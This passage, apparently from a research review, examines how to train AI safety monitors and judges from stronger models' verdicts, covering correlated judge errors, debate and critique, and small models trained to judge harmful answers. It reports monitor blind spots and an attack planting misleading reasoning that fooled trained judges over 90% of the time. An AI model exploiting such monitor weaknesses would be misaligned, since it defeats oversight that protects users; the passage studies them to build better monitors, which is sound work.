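A careless test could hide the problem. If the developer changed some correct verdicts at random and tested whether the checker found them, few of these planted errors would involve the blind spot. The checker would catch roughly 60% of them and look much better than it is.

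Goel and colleagues found that language models share many mistakes. Their similarity measure, like kappa, is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They had nine LLM judges decide, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to exam-style questions were right. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

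Using a checker from a different company may not solve this. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, so the study doesn't show how often current models share mistakes about harm or intent. But the safety judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong on some harmful requests, which suggests that models share mistakes in these judgements too.

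Critics can also pass their mistakes on to a judge. *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a post by Elasky and colleagues about their debate experiments, reports that for one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong may also be harder for the judge, which would explain some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that the judges were often simply approving what the critic said. Critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots, and the researchers plan to test pairs from different families.

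Two copies of a model may miss different things, though, if they have different tasks. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model wrote both the solutions and the critiques, and the critiques still helped the judge. A model told to look for faults may find some that it missed while writing.

### Using the best model for both jobs

A developer might want the most capable model available to act as both teacher and checker. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* provides some support for this. It ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline's, and again by how well they agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was better. The rank correlation was 0.97 on a set of mostly technical requests and 0.84 on a more open-ended set.

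These correlations leave out the hard cases, because the researchers discarded every comparison in which GPT-4o changed its preference when they swapped the order of the answers. That was more than half of the comparisons, and including them lowered the correlations to 0.79 and 0.74. GPT-4o's preferences were also the standard for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would do well on both. "Alignment" here means following instructions helpfully in general, so a model that judges these answers well may still be poor at judging deception.

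Models sometimes reject their own answers, which suggests that checking their own work can be useful, but a correlation between rankings doesn't show whether a model can catch its own mistakes. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how likely a model is to give an answer with how likely it is to call that answer correct. Some of the mismatch comes from wording. A model is more likely to write "heart attack" than "myocardial infarction" but should accept both, so the researchers adjusted each answer's probability for how common its wording is.

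On a test of following instructions, the adjustment raised the correlation between the two scores from 0.16 to 0.44 for Gemma 2 9B. Training the model to favour the answers it judged correct then raised the correlation to 0.63. The model also became better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and its accuracy as a judge didn't fall.

So a model's judgement can contain information that its answers don't fully use. But Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks on which the models judged better than they answered (following instructions, writing code and naming members of a category), and their training included some correct labels. The method could also make a model less useful as a check on itself, because if its answers and judgements come to agree even when both are wrong, it loses the disagreement that used to reveal some of its mistakes.

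### Training small models to judge safety

The experiment closest to training a monitor on a strong model's verdicts is in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In a preliminary test, training models to give safe answers didn't reliably make them better at recognising unsafe ones. Two small reasoning models gave fewer harmful answers after the training, but one became steadily worse at judging answers and the other stayed close to random guessing. The labels treated as correct came from another model, Llama Guard 3, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been Llama Guard's.

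They then trained three models on judging alone. Each model wrote eight answers to each of several thousand harmful and harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4 examined the answers against a list of safety concerns, explained any problems and gave a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". For each harmful request, the researchers kept one answer that Claude called safe and one that it called unsafe, and dropped the request if the answers didn't include both. They trained the models on the roughly 6,000 verdicts that remained.

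The table compares the original models with versions trained on examples of safe answers and versions trained on Claude's verdicts. The judging columns give F1 scores, where random guessing gets between 60 and 64. The last three columns give the share of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model size | Judging: original | Judging: safe answers | Judging: verdicts | Harmful: original | Harmful: safe answers | Harmful: verdicts |
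|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 48.4 | 32.2 | 85.9 | 56.0% | 30.0% | 21.6% |
| 8B | 71.6 | 59.3 | 89.0 | 48.4% | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| 14B | 71.1 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 44.4% | 18.4% | 6.8% |

Training on verdicts greatly improved the models' judging. It also improved their behaviour, although they were not trained to refuse requests. The 14B model fully answered 98.0% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 95.6% before training, so it did not become overcautious. Some attacks still worked. One that plants misleading reasoning in the prompt succeeded at least 90% of the time against each of the three models.

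The judging scores are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because Claude Sonnet 4 supplied both the training verdicts and the labels counted as correct in the test. The F1 of 89 measures how closely the small model learned to agree with Claude, including where Claude is wrong. The evidence on behaviour is more independent, because Llama Guard 3 classified which answers were harmful.

The explanations mattered more than the one-word verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues removed Claude's explanations from the training data, the 14B model's rate of harmful answers to the disguised requests rose from 6.8% to 22.4%. When they removed the verdicts and kept the explanations, it rose only to 7.6%. Checking only the verdicts could therefore leave the more influential part of the training data unchecked. A correct verdict with a bad explanation might teach a monitor to look for the wrong thing.

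The study does not describe any step for checking Claude's verdicts. It shows that a strong model's verdicts can be useful training data, but not whether critique or debate would have made them more useful.

### Labels improved by debate

Researchers have trained models on labels improved by debate, mostly in weak-to-strong experiments. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argued about whether an answer to a science question was correct. A weak model read their final explanations and labelled the answer, and a stronger model learned from the labels.

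Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, developed the idea further:

1. Two copies of a 14B model argue for opposite answers over three turns.
2. Four 7B models learn to pick the right answer with the help of a debate transcript. They train on correct labels, and each sees a different debate about every question.
3. The four models label new questions, and the researchers average their predictions.
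4. Another 14B model learns from these labels.

The first three columns of results cover science questions, yes-or-no reading questions and questions about everyday situations. The last column covers people's preferences between an AI assistant's replies.

| Model tested | Science | Reading | Everyday situations | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B teacher without debate | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
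| Student of that teacher | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Student of one teacher with debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Student of four teachers with debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

On science questions, the full method closed 76% of the gap between the 7B teacher and a student trained on correct labels, compared with 44% without debate. The absolute gain was 1.1 points, and a single teacher with debate gained only 0.2. Most of the benefit came from combining four teachers that had read different debates. Four teachers that shared one debate did little better than a single teacher, which fits the idea that labels improve most when their errors differ. But Lang and colleagues didn't test four teachers without debate, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from debate and how much from averaging.

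The preference data is the closest of the four to judgements of harm, but its results are uninformative. Even the student trained on correct labels scored 50.8%, barely above guessing. The paper reports that debate closed 70% of the gap on this task, but the whole gap was only two points, and the scores at both ends were close to chance.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a way to produce labels but did not train a model on them. Their published comparisons are mostly with consultancy, though a developer could also get labels by having the judge read each answer on its own. *When does debate help a weak judge* also reports scores for this simpler method and adds mathematics problems. The scores are macro-F1, so higher is better.

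| Strong model / judge | Task | Judge reads the answer alone | Judge after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.75 |
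| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Debate improved the labels substantially in three of the eight cases and slightly in a fourth. In the other four, it made little difference or made them worse. A developer would therefore have to test a particular pair of models before using debate to label training data.

Elasky and colleagues point out that the main benefit of debate, fewer wrong answers accepted, is especially valuable when the labels serve as rewards, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. When the labels train a monitor, both kinds of error have to stay low, because the monitor learns to miss deception from deceptive replies labelled honest and to raise false alarms from honest replies labelled deceptive.

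### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained the same small monitor on checked and unchecked verdicts about harm, honesty or intent and compared the results. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on verdicts but did not vary the checking. Lang and colleagues varied the help their teachers received, but the students were larger than the teachers and mostly answered questions about facts and reading. Kenton and colleagues used critiques to improve the rewards for a model that solved mathematics problems, but did not train a monitor.

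A fair comparison would also account for cost. If checking a verdict triples its cost, a developer could buy either 10,000 checked verdicts or 30,000 unchecked ones. An experimenter could train one monitor on each set, and a third on 10,000 unchecked verdicts. If the teacher's errors are mostly random, the larger unchecked set might work as well as the checked one. If the errors are systematic and the checker catches them, the checked set should train a clearly better monitor. If the checker misses the same errors the teacher makes, checking might barely improve the monitor.

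For harm, the people who label the test replies would also have to apply the same written standard as the teacher. Otherwise, the test results would mix the monitor's mistakes with disagreements about the standard.
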